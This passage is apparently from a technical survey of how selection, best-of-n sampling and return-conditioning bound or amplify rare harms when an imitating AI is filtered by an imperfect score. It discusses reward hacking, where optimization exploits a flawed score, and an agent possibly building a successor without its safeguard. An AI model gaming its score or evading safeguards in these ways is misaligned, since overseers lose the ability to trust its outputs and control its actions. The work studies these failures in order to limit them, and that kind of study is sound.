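The 2022 paper illustrates this with a travel agency whose imitator learns to choose restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million candidate models to choose from. At one point, plausible candidates assigned probabilities of 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.44 to the same recommendation, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left.

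The guarantee follows almost immediately from the minimum. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true demonstrator, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true demonstrator is always among the plausible candidates. In that case ν(a) can never exceed the demonstrator's probability of taking the action, so for any policy Q,

KL(Q‖P) ≤ KL(Q‖ν)

A KL limit relative to the pessimistic imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit relative to the human. Actions the human would never take have probability zero and remain at zero. Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe the change as one from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

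Taking the minimum also removes the modeling error from the bound for conditioning. Suppose a fraction p of the imitator's attempts produce a complete script without help and pass the company's speed test. No script is more likely under ν than under the programmers, so the harm rate among the accepted scripts is at most h/p, the same bound as for an exact copy. But p may be much smaller than for an exact copy, since many attempts will end in a request for help.

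The guarantee is weaker for a long run in which the imitator and the demonstrator take turns. An action can happen either because the imitator chooses it or because the imitator asks the demonstrator, who then chooses it. If the imitator asks with probability θ, the action can become up to 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator alone, and these factors multiply over many steps. The 2022 paper's bound on the probability of a bad event over a whole run falls only with roughly the cube of the logarithm of the event's original probability.

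Requests for help do become rarer. The 2022 paper proves that the sum of the cubed request probabilities over all time is finite, but its upper bound on that sum grows roughly as the fourth power of the inverse of the demonstrator's prior weight. For the travel agency, if all candidates start equally likely, the bound is about 10^50. The 487 requests show that the bound can be extremely pessimistic, though one small simulated example is little evidence of what would happen with human writers.

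Two assumptions are harder to avoid. The true demonstrator must be among the candidates, which is unrealistic for any actual person, and the developer must set α without knowing the demonstrator's prior weight. There is also no practical version of the method. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the plausible candidates, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

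Another objection is that the remedy limits what an AI can achieve. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion wrote that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves, and argued that people can often recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when it requires steps they might never have taken. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this. They expect their method to permit decently superhuman performance, but not the best that an unrestricted system could achieve.

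### Later work on agreement and caution

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) comes closest to a usable version. Its algorithm needs several models and a way to compute the probability each assigns to an output. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model, then accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to that output, divided by the average of all of them. If it rejects R outputs in a row, it gives no answer. When s = 1, the numerator is the lowest probability, as in the pessimistic imitator.

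Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average harm rate of the s safest models, and the user doesn't need to know which models those are. This protects against errors peculiar to a few models but not against errors the models share, and models trained on much the same text probably share many. If even the safest models produce a harm a thousand times as often as people do, the bound is R times that higher rate.

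The algorithm also depends on how much the models' distributions overlap. If two of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by 20%, the chance of getting no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, or about 35% for ten rounds. Kalai and colleagues warn that ordinary language models may overlap far less, and that the overlap may shrink exponentially as the output gets longer. The method is therefore more promising for yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers than for server scripts.

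In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can make irreparable mistakes and can ask a mentor what to do. They assume that what the agent learns in one situation applies to similar ones, less reliably the less similar they are. Under this assumption, the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of requests both go to zero over time. But if it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, their bound implies that reducing the average shortfall tenfold could take 10^22 times as many steps.

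In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use the open-mindedness behind the 2024 theorem as a safeguard. Their agent maximizes reward directly instead of staying close to an imitator. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward as low as −L, where L is very large. When something happens for the first time, the agent can't exclude the simple hypothesis that the event leads to −L from then on. This lowers its expected reward, and if that falls below a fixed threshold, a trusted mentor takes over. The agent also lets a mentor act for periods that start at random, so that it can learn good strategies. The chance of starting such a period falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million.

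Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own optimizing never causes a given simple event before a mentor has caused it. The required L doubles with each bit in the event's description, so an event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L of at least about 10^30 times an unknown constant. The agent is uncomputable, and it avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones. It might also build a successor that lacks the safeguard, and a mentor who took over afterwards might be unable to stop that successor.

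Too much caution can make such an agent useless. In a forum post, michaelcohen discussed an earlier pessimistic agent designed with Marcus Hutter, and a commenter noted that an agent cautious enough for us to be confident it is safe might always defer to its mentor.

Developers can already apply pessimism to the reward instead of the imitator. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model fine-tuned to avoid overrating outputs. Policies trained with a KL penalty did much better than those trained without one when the reward model was ordinary, but worse when it was pessimistic. A pessimistic reward model reduces the incentive to exploit a flawed score, but it doesn't make the imitator a closer copy of the human. The imitator could still write a harmful script, which would rank high if it really was fast.

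## What theorems say about selecting with an imperfect score

The limits on harm depend on how strictly the company selects, not on how good its score is. What the company gets in return does depend on the score. A common way to study this is to write the proxy score U as true quality V plus an error X:

U = V + X

For the server scripts, V is how good a script really is. X is everything that makes a script fast without making it better, such as a quiet server during the timing run or a missing backup check.

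### The normal case

Suppose true quality V and error X are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their sum, the score, then has a standard deviation of √2. The top thousandth of a normal distribution averages 3.37 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected scripts have an average score of 3.37 × √2, or about 4.8. Half of this average comes from quality and half from error, so selection raises true quality by about 2.4. A score without error would have raised it by about 3.4.

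| Share selected | Largest possible increase in a harm | Gain in score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 times | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 times | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 times | 7.0 | 3.5 |

With a margin of 100, the company can gain 1.9 in quality without knowing how harm and speed are related. Selecting one in a million instead of one in a thousand adds only 1.1 to quality but raises the upper bound on harm by another factor of 1,000.

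In general, quality's share of the gain in score equals its share of the score's variance. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of quality, this share is one fifth, and selecting the top thousandth raises quality by only 1.5 of its standard deviations. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows quality and error to be correlated. If quality has variance a, error has variance b, and their covariance is c, quality's share becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which is still one half when the variances are equal.

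The score predicts quality much less well within the selected group. In the equal-variance example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 among all scripts but only 0.25 among the top thousandth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this correlation falls to zero, though very slowly, as selection becomes stricter. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the normal case benign because average quality keeps rising even as the correlation disappears.

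### Light and heavy tails

The normal distribution has light tails, meaning extreme values are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves what happens with other distributions when one conditions on U ≥ t and keeps raising t. Both of its theorems about conditioning assume that error and quality are independent.

If the error's tail is light enough that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero, the average quality of the selected outputs grows without limit. This holds for any distribution of quality that has a finite mean and no upper bound.

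The result for heavy tails requires the error to be subexponential, which roughly means that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The tail of quality must also be lighter than the tail of the error by more than a factor of t. Under these conditions,

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V]

so the strictest selection produces outputs no better, on average, than the base distribution.

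*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that grew into the paper, explains the difference. Fewer than 1% of normal draws that reach four standard deviations also reach five, so a very high total most likely comes from fairly high values of both quality and error. When both tails are heavier than an exponential distribution's, one enormous value is more likely than two large ones. If errors have the heavier tail, the enormous value is nearly always an error.

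Suppose the distributions are normal, as before, but a timing bug makes one random script in 10,000 look impossibly fast. If the company selects the top hundredth, the bug hardly matters. In the top thousandth, a tenth of the scripts have the bug, and the gain in quality falls from 2.4 to 2.2. In the top ten-thousandth, every script has it and the gain is zero, even though a harm could be up to 10,000 times as frequent. Stricter selection doesn't solve the problem under a truly heavy tail, because there is always a rarer and larger error to find.

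A KL penalty doesn't solve this problem either. If the score has a heavy tail, a policy can return outputs that score above t with probability c/t, for a constant c. This raises the average score by about c or more, but the KL divergence from the base distribution shrinks to zero as t grows. Best-of-n can't do this, because it makes no output more than n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the average score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n.

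### Measurements of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which developers use to score text, for heavy-tailed scores. One was a small model from the OpenAssistant project and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal. On random strings of tokens, the small model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous.

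They also searched for strings that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and an average score only about 0.02 higher. Conditioning on a high score would raise the average far more for the same divergence.

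This is decent evidence that these two models have light-tailed scores on ordinary text. But a sample of 16,000 can easily miss an error that occurs once in a million outputs, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. Experiments with other reward models have also found that true quality falls under heavy optimization, which light-tailed errors that are independent of quality cannot explain. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that real errors depend on quality.

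### When the error depends on quality

Independence is the least plausible assumption in these theorems. One commenter on the forum post gives the example of an expert judging research proposals. The expert's opinion is normally a good guide to a proposal's quality, but a proposal written with superhuman skill at manipulation could destroy that relationship entirely, and the resulting error would not resemble random noise.

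Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can stop selection from working. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact except for mediocre outputs, those within one standard deviation of average quality, where the error has a standard deviation of 2. A mediocre output can score above 10 with an error of about 9, which is far more likely than an output having a true quality above 10. Nearly all the outputs selected for scoring above 10 are therefore mediocre.

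The limit of average quality is one standard deviation, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because among mediocre outputs, the better ones need a smaller error to reach the threshold. The gain is still capped, but it would be unlimited if the score were as inaccurate for excellent outputs as for mediocre ones.

Selection can also make outputs worse on average than those of the base distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the score's error has the same mean and variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heaviest for the worst outputs. As selection becomes stricter, the average quality of the selected outputs falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which quality can't go below zero and the worst outputs tend to have the largest errors. Stricter selection then drives average quality to zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter.

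Heavy tails aren't necessary for a decline. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers answers that are either right or wrong, with normally distributed scores in each group. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n improves at first and then gets worse. The turning point is roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

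where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. With standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, a gap of 1 between the means puts the turning point at about seven draws. A gap of 2 moves it to about 3,000. An n that works well on one problem may therefore be much too large for another. *Whether or Where?* (2026) treats the existence of a decline and its location as separate questions, and uses outcomes already labeled as right or wrong to help set the number of draws.

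One guarantee needs neither independence nor light tails. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from the correlation r between score and quality under the base distribution and bounds the change in quality using the chi-squared divergence. If each gain is measured in its own standard deviations, the bound is

quality gain ≥ (score gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))/r

The bound follows from splitting the score into a part proportional to quality and a remainder uncorrelated with quality. The remainder has variance 1 − r², and a policy with chi-squared divergence χ² can change the remainder's average by at most the square-root term.

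The guaranteed gain quickly falls to zero as selection gets stricter. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.71, selecting the top half guarantees a gain of 0.13 standard deviations, but selecting the top tenth guarantees no gain. With a correlation of 0.99, selecting the top hundredth guarantees a gain of about 1.3 standard deviations, but selecting the top thousandth guarantees none. Actual gains can be much larger, as the normal example shows, but relying on them requires an assumption about the errors.

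### Coverage and the best possible result

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* how well any selection method can do with an imperfect score. They measure the score's inaccuracy by its mean squared error ε² over the base distribution. They measure a method's success by its regret, which is how far the average true quality of its outputs falls below that of a good comparison policy π*.

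The result depends on coverage, or how much probability the base distribution P gives to the outputs that π* favors. Huang and colleagues measure it with

C = Σ π*(x)²/P(x) = 1 + χ²(π*‖P)

A large C means poor coverage. If π* samples from the best thousandth of scripts, C is 1,000.

For any selection method and any C of at least 16 that the base distribution allows, they prove that there is a case with regret of at least

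¼ · √(C · ε²)

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, the score's typical error ε is 0.01 and C is 1,000. The lower bound is then about 0.08, however much computing power the company uses, because ε² is an average over all scripts. The mean squared error can be 0.0001 over all scripts but 0.1 over the best thousandth, where the typical error would be 0.32. The score can therefore be nearly perfect on ordinary scripts and still be too inaccurate on the rare ones to show which are good.

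For best-of-n with quality between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that regret is at most a constant times

C · ln(1/ε)/n + √(n · ε²)

Drawing more outputs makes the batch more likely to contain a good one, so the first term shrinks. The second term grows because best-of-n can make any output up to n times as likely, including those the score overrates. The mean squared error among the winners can therefore be up to n times that under the base distribution. With ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at n = 100 and reaches 1, the whole range of quality, at n = 10,000. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which regret grows this way. This is a form of reward hacking, in which optimizing a score exploits its errors instead of improving quality.

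Even with the best n, regret can be proportional to ε^(2/3) rather than ε, which is worse when the error is small. But if π* makes no output more than about C times as likely as the base distribution does, a well-chosen n nearly matches the lower bound. This condition holds when π* samples from the correct answers.

### Selecting with a chi-squared penalty

The number of draws has two jobs in best-of-n. It determines how many good outputs the method can find and how far the method trusts the score. Huang and colleagues separate these with a policy that maximizes the average score minus β times a chi-squared penalty. Its distribution is

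Q(x) = P(x) · max(0, (r(x) − λ)/β)

where r is the proxy score and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Outputs that score below λ never appear. Above λ, the density ratio rises in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially.

To sample from this policy, the developer draws a batch of outputs and uses their scores to estimate λ. The developer then draws new outputs, accepting each with a probability proportional to its density ratio, and stops at the first acceptance. More draws bring the result closer to the intended distribution but don't change that distribution, so they don't cause further reward hacking. With the right β, regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, but choosing that β requires knowing C and ε, and developers usually don't know them.

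Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using answers from Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer, with margins of error of about one point.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
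| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, choosing among 8,192 answers was worse than taking the first one. With the two largest reward models, the methods did about equally well. The comparison gives the chi-squared method an advantage, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192. They suspect the differences are small because each answer is either right or wrong, a case where their theory predicts best-of-n does well.

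A milder change is to choose among the n draws at random, giving higher-scoring outputs a greater chance of being picked. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) finds that this reduces reward hacking, especially when the reward model is poor. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts how cautiously it selects for each prompt according to the shape of the score's upper tail.

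### Counting wins instead of average quality

Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They define success as win rate against the base distribution, counting wins by true quality rather than by the score. They measure the score's inaccuracy by its pairwise error ε_pw, how often the score ranks two outputs from the base distribution in a different order than their true quality.

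Up to constants and logarithms, they prove that the shortfall in win rate under best-of-n is at most

n · ε_pw + E_n(π*‖P)

The last term is the part of π*'s probability that exceeds n times the base probability. If π* samples from the best thousandth, the term is 1 − n/1,000, which reaches zero at n = 1,000. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same form for every method, so no method can beat a well-tuned best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor.

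Too large an n still leads to reward hacking, because the first term grows with n. If the score misorders 1% of pairs, the bound guarantees nothing once n reaches 100. Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw N outputs and return a random one from the top N/M. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, though they derive it by seeking the best win rate rather than by limiting harm. Drawing more outputs doesn't increase reward hacking, because the cap on the density ratio depends on M, not N.

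The results differ because the measures treat rare outputs differently. Huang and colleagues' difficult cases involve a few rare outputs whose scores are far from their true quality. These outputs can change average quality a great deal, but in a win rate each counts as only one win or loss, however large the difference in quality.

A score can do well on one measure of error and badly on the other. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the ranking, so a score can have a large squared error and still order every pair correctly. If most outputs are almost equally good, tiny errors can put them in the wrong order. Sriraman and Block construct a case in which the squared error is negligible but the score orders nearly a quarter of pairs wrongly.

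Win rate is a sensible goal for a chatbot whose developers learn about quality only by asking people which of two replies they prefer. It is a poor goal for the server scripts, because losing the backups does far more harm than waiting for a slow script. Sriraman and Block prove that average quality can fall short by an arbitrarily large amount even as the pairwise error goes to zero.

### Harms the score never measures

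All these theorems are about lost quality. If the company's idea of true quality doesn't include the backups, a script that wipes them can have both a high score and high true quality. Best-of-n could then make the harm n times as frequent even if the score were perfect.

Defining true quality to include the harm gives only limited protection. Suppose scripts that wipe the backups have lower quality than all others. If the error is independent of quality, these scripts are never more likely than the rest to reach a given score, because they need a larger error to do so. Selection therefore can't make them more common. But when a script is fast because it skips the backup check, the skipped check causes both its low quality and its large error, so the independence assumption excludes the case the company is worried about.

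The accuracy measures can also miss rare harms. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and one script in 10,000 wipes the backups, a score could give every such script full marks and still have a typical error of 0.01. Win rate is no more sensitive, because wiping the backups in one script in 1,000 lowers a policy's win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The remedies for reward hacking limit unmeasured harms because they cap the density ratio. Setting M = 100 in Sriraman and Block's method would use the company's whole margin. Huang and colleagues' method caps the ratio at about 1/β when scores run from 0 to 1, so β = 0.01 gives roughly the same protection. A developer who tunes M or β only for quality might choose a much looser cap, since the harm would not show up in measured quality.

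## Conditioning on a high return when luck matters

A script doesn't change between when the company selects it and when it runs. But an agent that plays a game, or repairs servers while customers are using them, acts in a partly random environment. If the company trains such an agent on the episodes that went well, the agent learns the actions in those episodes but can't reproduce the luck that helped them succeed. This lowers its performance, and it can also make a rare harm more frequent than the limit allows.

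### How a return-conditioned agent chooses actions

In 2019 Jürgen Schmidhuber and others proposed return-conditioning under the name "upside-down reinforcement learning". Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea in *Decision Transformer* to the kind of network used for language models. They worked on offline reinforcement learning, where the analyst has a fixed log of past behavior and can't change how it was generated (Rawat 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

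For each step of a recorded episode, Chen and colleagues compute the return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end. They place it before the state and action, and train the model to predict each action from everything before it. To use the model, a person enters a target return and the starting state. After every action, the program subtracts the reward just earned from the target. If the target was 100 points and the agent has scored 30, the model predicts the action that usually comes before another 70 points.

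*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for what such a model learns from unlimited data:

π(a|s) = P(a|s) · P(g|s, a)/P(g|s)

Here P describes the demonstrator acting in the environment, s is the current state, a is an action, and g is the target return. This is Bayes' rule, applied at every step. If an action leads to the target return three times as often as the demonstrator's actions do on average, the conditioned policy takes it three times as often as the demonstrator does.

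Chen and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on random walks through a graph, and it found shortest paths when they asked for the highest return. It outscored plain imitation in three of four Atari games and did slightly worse in the fourth. They also tried imitating only the top X% of the data, ranked by return, which is close to how Carey built quantilizers. On most tasks, Decision Transformer did about as well as this filtered imitation with the best choice of X, so asking for a high return has a similar effect to filtering for it.

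In these games and simulated robots, the same action nearly always has the same result, so the tests show little about what happens when luck matters.

### When the records contain luck

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows the problem with a one-step game. A safe action always returns 1. A gamble returns 1 half the time, but its losses make its average return −2.5. A second gamble is worse on average and never returns exactly 1. The recorded player picks each of the three actions equally often.

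Two thirds of the records with a return of 1 come from the safe action, and one third from the gamble. An agent asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the agent has already learned the proportions correctly. It never sees the lost gambles, because those records have a different return.

The chain rule for KL divergence separates what the agent can repeat from what it can't. Let P now be the base distribution over whole episodes, including the environment's responses, and let Q be the distribution after conditioning on an event of probability p. The total divergence is ln(1/p), as for any conditioning, and it splits into two sums:

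ln(1/p) = Σ E_Q[KL of the next action] + Σ E_Q[KL of the environment's next response]

Each term compares Q with P, given everything that has happened so far. In the game, p is 1/2 and the total is 0.69 nats. The actions account for 0.46 nats, because the safe action becomes twice as likely and the worse gamble disappears. Luck accounts for the other 0.23 nats, because the better gamble always wins in the selected records but only half the time in reality. When the agent plays the game, it reproduces the new action probabilities, but the gamble's odds of winning don't change.

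*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes a related problem in methods that infer actions by assuming a good outcome. These methods score an action by averaging e^value over its possible outcomes and taking the logarithm. An action with a 1% chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise worth nothing, scores 5.4, so the agent would prefer it to a guaranteed 5 even though its average value is only 0.1.

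According to *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018), inferring actions by conditioning on a high return assumes that chance events in the environment will turn out favorably. The usual remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities at their true values and let only the action probabilities change. The result is ordinary reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied behavior.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return may only mean that the opponent played badly, which is also luck. An earlier method labeled actions with the return expected against a worst-case opponent, but those labels are accurate only if the environment is deterministic.

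Paster and colleagues tested return-conditioning on their gambling game and on two harder games, Connect Four and a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048. In Connect Four, the opponent sometimes neglected the rightmost column, and part of the data came from a player who always used that column. In 2048, the agent got a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. They compared a return-conditioned Decision Transformer with CQL, which estimates the value of each action, and with their own method, ESPER. The highest possible average return was 1 in every game.

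| Game | Return-conditioned | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are each method's best results, averaged over three training runs. The paper is inconsistent about Connect Four, since its text says the return-conditioned agent never averaged more than 0.2. In 2048, increasing the data from 250,000 to five million frames didn't improve the return-conditioned agent.

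ESPER replaces each episode's return with the average return of a group of similar episodes. One network sorts the episodes into groups, and another tries to predict the environment's next response from the group label. The first network is trained to make the labels useless for that prediction, so that they reflect what the player did rather than luck. The agent then learns to choose actions given a target average return.

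### When the method finds a good policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far a return-conditioned agent can fall short of its target. Suppose an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and the target goes down by exactly the reward earned at each step. Let α be the lowest probability, over all starting states, that the demonstrator achieves the target return. Let ε be the highest probability, at any step, that the reward or next state differs from its usual value. Then

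average shortfall ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

A rare target therefore magnifies the effect of the environment's randomness, much as conditioning magnifies an imitator's errors. With ten steps and a target that the demonstrator reaches once in 100 episodes, an ε of one in 1,000 gives a bound of 10.2, which is more than the highest possible return. An ε of one in 100,000 gives a bound of 0.1. In a fully deterministic environment, an agent asked for the best achievable return gets it, provided the demonstrator sometimes does.

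Very little randomness is enough to cause a large loss. Suppose one action always returns 0.99, while another returns 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise. An agent conditioned on a return of 1 always takes the second action and averages 0.01. Conditioning on 0.99 would solve this, but in another example no target works. One action succeeds 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, but the demonstrator takes the better one only 1% of the time. Each action then produces half of all successes, so an agent conditioned on success chooses between them with equal probability.

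Even in a deterministic environment, conditioning on a high return can require an impractical amount of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a game of H steps with a better and a worse route, in which any modest total return is more likely to have come from the worse one. Only totals above H/2 are more likely to have come from the better route, and the demonstrator reaches those at most once in 10^(H/2) episodes. For a game of 20 steps, that is at most once in ten billion episodes. If a developer did manage to condition on such a total, doing so could also increase harm ten-billionfold.

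Methods that estimate the value of individual steps can avoid this problem, because they can join the good beginning of one episode to the good ending of another. These methods did better than return-conditioning on most of the standard data sets that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried. Return-conditioning did well on a pen-handling task where the data consisted of only 25 high-quality human demonstrations.

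### What imitating success optimizes

If return-conditioning doesn't generally find the best policy, what does it optimize? Russo answers this for episodes that either succeed or fail, and for an agent that exactly imitates the actions in successful ones. Let v(s) be the chance of success from state s under the base policy, and v(s, a) the chance after taking action a there. The formula for the conditioned policy becomes

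π(a|s) = P(a|s) · v(s, a)/v(s)

The density ratio of an action is therefore v(s, a)/v(s), its chance of success relative to the average. Russo defines action-influence as the variance of this ratio under the base policy. It is large when the choice of action matters a great deal for success, and zero when it doesn't matter at all. Since the ratio averages 1, its variance is also the chi-squared divergence between the new and old policies. Averaging v(s, a)/v(s) under the new policy and subtracting 1 gives the same number again, so in every state

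relative improvement = chi-squared divergence = action-influence

The improvement here is the gain from using the new policy for one action and then returning to the old one. Following the new policy throughout gains at least as much from every state.

Success conditioning solves what researchers call a trust-region problem. It makes the largest first-order improvement within a chi-squared limit on how far the policy can change. Action-influence sets this limit, which weights each state by how often it occurs in successful episodes. A developer can also use the identity as a check, because comparing the two policies on the recorded successes gives an estimate of the improvement without running the new agent.

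Conditioning on success sometimes improves a policy only slightly. Russo's example has two actions that succeed with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505, and a base policy that takes each half the time. Conditioning on success makes the policy take the better action with probability 0.505, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always taking the better action would raise it to 0.505, so conditioning closes only 1% of the gap.

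Repeated rounds of success conditioning converge to the best policy that uses only actions the base policy sometimes takes. Brun and Sun (2026) prove this in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, answering a question that Russo left open. In Russo's example, each round multiplies the odds of the better action by 0.505/0.495, so the agent needs about 230 rounds to choose it 99% of the time.

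Brun and Sun see this slowness as a source of stability, but it limits only the change in each round, and the changes compound over rounds as they do in repeated best-of-n.

Developers can speed up improvement by counting only returns above a high threshold as successes. Russo shows the danger of this with an example of 100 actions whose returns lie between 0 and 1. One action reliably returns about 0.9. The other 99 are volatile, averaging 0.5 with most returns near 0 or 1. At a threshold of 0.8, the reliable action succeeds 92% of the time and a typical volatile one 30%. At 0.99, those figures fall to 1.5% and 6.4%, so conditioning favors the volatile actions and lowers the average return.

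### A dangerous shift in a two-round game

Russo proves that exact success conditioning can't lower the success rate. But it can cause a dangerous shift toward harms that count as successes and, in a random environment, toward harms that count as failures.

Consider a game with two rounds. In each round, the player either gambles or passes, and the base policy gambles with probability 0.1. A gamble wins half the time, and a win ends the game as a success. A player who hasn't won by the end of the second round has failed. The base policy's success rate is

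p = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975

so conditioning on success can make any kind of episode at most 1/p, or 10.3, times as frequent among the selected episodes.

An agent trained to imitate the actions in those episodes always gambles in the second round, because only a gamble can lead to success there. In the first round, a gamble leads to success with probability 0.525, counting the second chance after a loss. The agent therefore gambles in that round with probability 0.1 × 0.525/0.0975, or 0.54.

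| | Base policy | Successful episodes | Deployed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles in round 1 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Wins, if it gambles in round 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Gambles twice | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.27 |
| Loses two gambles | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Succeeds | 0.0975 | 1 | 0.63 |

Gambling twice is 54 times as common under the deployed agent as under the base policy, far above the supposed limit of 10.3. Among the successful episodes it is only 5.1 times as common, so the limit holds there. In nearly all the successful episodes that began with a gamble, the agent won at once and never had to make a second decision. The deployed agent loses half its first gambles, and then gambles again because every successful episode that reached the second round included a gamble there.

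Suppose that losing two gambles destroys the company's backups. Filtering removes every game in which this happens, because each one is a failure, so a reviewer who read the entire training set would find none. Yet the deployed agent destroys the backups in 13% of games, compared with 0.25% before filtering.

The success rate still rises, as Russo's theorem guarantees. But nearly all of the base policy's failures come from harmless passing, while more than a third of the deployed agent's failures destroy the backups. A label that records only success or failure does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

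The problem is hard to detect from the divergences. Conditioning on success gives a divergence of 2.33 nats, of which 1.72 come from the actions and 0.61 from luck. The deployed agent's KL divergence from the base policy is 2.28 nats, slightly below that total. It is higher than 1.72 because the agent reaches the second round more often than the successful episodes did. In Russo's chi-squared limit, the state after a lost gamble has a weight of only 0.026, its frequency in successful episodes, but the deployed agent reaches that state in 27% of games.

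The excess over 1/p comes from bad luck. For any successful episode,

1/p = (product of v(s, a)/v(s) over the actions) × (product of v(s′)/v(s, a) over the responses)

where s′ is the state after the environment responds, and v is 1 once the agent has succeeded. The first product is the density ratio that matters for the deployed agent. The second shows how much the environment's responses raised or lowered the chance of success. Losing the first gamble lowers that chance from 0.525 to 0.05, and winning the second raises it from 0.5 to 1. Together they multiply the chance by 0.19, so the product over the actions has to be 10.3/0.19, or 54.

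With more rounds, the actual increase moves further from the supposed limit. The table shows how often the player gambles and loses in every round.

| Rounds | Supposed limit (1/p) | Base policy | Deployed agent | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 10.3 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 7.4 | 54 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 39 | 207 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 1,900 | 1,670 |

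Extra rounds make success more likely, so 1/p falls and conditioning looks milder. But they also give the agent more chances to repeat a gamble that has just failed. The product of 1/v(s) over all the decisions in an episode does hold as a limit, but it is loose. For two rounds it is 10.3 × 20, or about 205.

### Where the harm bound still holds

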